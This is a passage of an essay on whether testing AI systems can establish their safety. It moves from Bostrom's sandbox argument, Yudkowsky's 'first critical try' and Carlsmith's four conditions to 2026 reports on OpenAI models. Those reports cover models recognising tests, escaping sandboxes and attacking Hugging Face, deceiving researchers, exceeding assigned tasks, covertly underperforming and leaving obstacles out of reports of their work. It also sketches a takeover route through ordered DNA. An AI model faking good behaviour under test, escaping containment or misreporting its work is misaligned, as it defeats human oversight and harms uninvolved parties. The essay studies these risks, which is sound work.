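In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a more deliberate kind of failure. People might keep an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and release it only once it had behaved cooperatively for long enough. But if the AI understood its situation and wanted something its makers would reject, it would have good reason to cooperate in order to get out. Safe and dangerous systems would therefore both appear to behave well in the sandbox.

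The force of this depends on how often a dangerous system recognises a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system in ten would cause a disaster if released, and that safe systems always pass. If the dangerous ones never realise they are in a test, and pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the risk from 10% to

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

If dangerous systems always recognise the test and always pass, the risk remains 10%, however many tests the developers run. If they recognise only some tests, repetition helps a great deal. A dangerous system that recognises half of its tests passes any one of them 52.5% of the time, and passes ten in a row only about 0.16% of the time. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but tests of the most dangerous behaviour probably share telltale features, such as an unguarded password or an implausibly easy theft.

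Bostrom wrote about hypothetical systems, but developers now face the problem in practice. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. The model's written reasoning had also become much harder to monitor. OpenAI accepted that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed in a test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

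Many models may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still do exactly what they would have done otherwise. Bostrom's argument also needs an AI with a lasting aim that it is willing to postpone. There is much less evidence for that, or for Cotra's claim that models learn to play the training game, than for models recognising tests. Still, the Astra findings show that developers can no longer rely on a good test result as much as they could when models rarely noticed the test.

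### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* applies these difficulties to AI development as a whole. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weak systems, but he argues that at some level of ability, an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone. Developers must therefore get it right the first time they run a system at that level. Human ratings could not train the AI out of a lethal act, because the operators would be dead before they could rate it. He made this argument again with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

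He thinks the difficulty comes almost entirely from having no second chance. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would work out in a hundred years which ideas are sound, and with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they might build a safe superintelligence in six months. He doubts they can build one in time and without a fatal mistake.

The claim depends on how suddenly an AI becomes powerful. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins, persuades someone to mix the results, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. If something like that is possible, a single failure would leave nobody to correct it. If Pinker is right that an AI must learn about the world gradually, at the speed events happen, an early attempt is more likely to fail, or to do great harm that people survive. There would then be many critical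 tries, and the objection would regain some force, but each try would be dangerous and the harm could be dreadful.

The critical try can also come without an abrupt change. An AI doing ordinary office work may gain access to payment systems, then to laboratories, then to the company's own AI research, without its developers ever deciding to run something lethal. Small steps give the developers more evidence along the way, but make it easier to miss the step after which a failure cannot be undone.

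### From safe tests to dangerous options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He thinks it is the most fundamental difficulty in giving AI safe motives, but not a hopeless one. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also managed the moon landing on the first attempt that mattered. An AI needs to behave well only with the dangerous options it actually meets, not with every imaginable one.

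His friend is a human being, though, and Carlsmith has long experience of how humans behave. For an AI, he sets out what would have to be true in four steps:

1. The AI follows instructions in situations where developers can safely test it, and they can judge accurately whether it does.
2. It is not faking this good behaviour.
3. It continues to follow instructions when it meets dangerous options.
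4. Its instructions rule out the catastrophe.

The fourth condition is fairly easy to meet when bad outcomes are conspicuous. Carlsmith expects that sabotage, harming people and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions, and no one would think that a request to cure a patient permits killing her. Human review was designed to meet the condition about safe situations. That condition need not be met perfectly, since an AI that has learned to cheat will not necessarily try to kill everyone, though Carlsmith considers that an open question. Anthropic found that learning to cheat also led to sabotage, which is a reason to keep the question open.

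There is much less room for error if an AI fakes good behaviour, as Bostrom described, because safe tests may not expose the faking. Carlsmith points out that even an AI that isn't faking may act differently in a new situation. He also warns that fewer tests are safe as AIs become more capable. For example, a closed network is a safe place to test a clumsy AI hacker, but may not be for a brilliant one.

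His reasons for hope come mostly from what developers can do to an AI but not to a person. They can test it in an enormous number of situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests at every stage of training. They may also learn to read its internal workings. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse an offer of world domination. He expects the necessary research to take a great deal of AI labour, so people would again face the problem of checking an AI's work.

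Simulation is the most direct way to obtain this evidence. Developers can give an AI a fake company, a fake network and a tempting opportunity, and see what it does. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported that it was better at staying within its authorised scope. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never tried to get around an automatic safeguard that Sol had tried to get around 5% of the time. The improvement is large, and the sample is far better than a handful of staged tests. But even if all 54,000 tasks had given Astra a chance to get around the safeguard, zero attempts would be compatible with a true rate of one in 18,000.

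Releasing a system in stages reduces the harm it can do before anyone intervenes, which makes Christiano's k smaller. This works well for failures that are common or that grow out of ordinary use, but a trial of 10 million uses would have only about a 10% chance of containing an act that arises once in 100 million. Staged release also doesn't help with harm that occurs before any release. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that, under OpenAI's own rules, a model at the highest level of hacking ability needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans.

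### Breakouts and a cancelled release

In 2026, developers had several failures that they could see and survive. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI meant them to stay in a sandbox. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they escaped through a software weakness. Anthropic and other developers have also disclosed cases where their models acted on outside systems without permission.

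OpenAI then cut many of the connections between its test environments and the outside world, but kept some for tasks such as logging. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every remaining service connecting those environments to the outside. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and said it had found no route an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October and now trains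 its most advanced models without internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system later that month, and by then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Much of this evidence supports the objection. The conduct was conspicuous, nobody mistook it for success, and it led to a pause, repairs and stricter rules. September's breakout was much smaller than July's. Unlike Bostrom's patient deceiver, the agents misbehaved inside the test, where doing so was most likely to have consequences for them.

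But a sandbox is supposed to let a system fail safely, and in July the failure affected a company that had not agreed to take part. The lesson from July did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI's repairs mostly closed off ways out of the sandbox, and more capable models will be better at finding new ones. In tests with recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, the newest version of Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is Yudkowsky's change of options on a small scale, since a weaker model would probably have stayed in the same sandbox because it had no way out.

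OpenAI's decision in late September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence for the objection. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's milder public explanation was that the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done. Either way, people inspected a system before release, disliked what they saw and kept it from the public at some commercial cost, as Pinker said engineers would.

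In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that still reached the Critical level for hacking ability, to all its paying subscribers in two of its products. On 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety card for the new model, described in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), reports that it more often omits obstacles it met when describing its work and shows more signs of recognising tests. In early tests it also resisted attempts to bypass its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. The quick replacement could mean that the faults were easy to correct, but these findings are less encouraging.

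Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says it is investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach its High level for helping to improve AI systems, so unreliable reports could now affect the research on its successors. Before widening the model's internal use, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which monitors its models and can stop a task while it is running.
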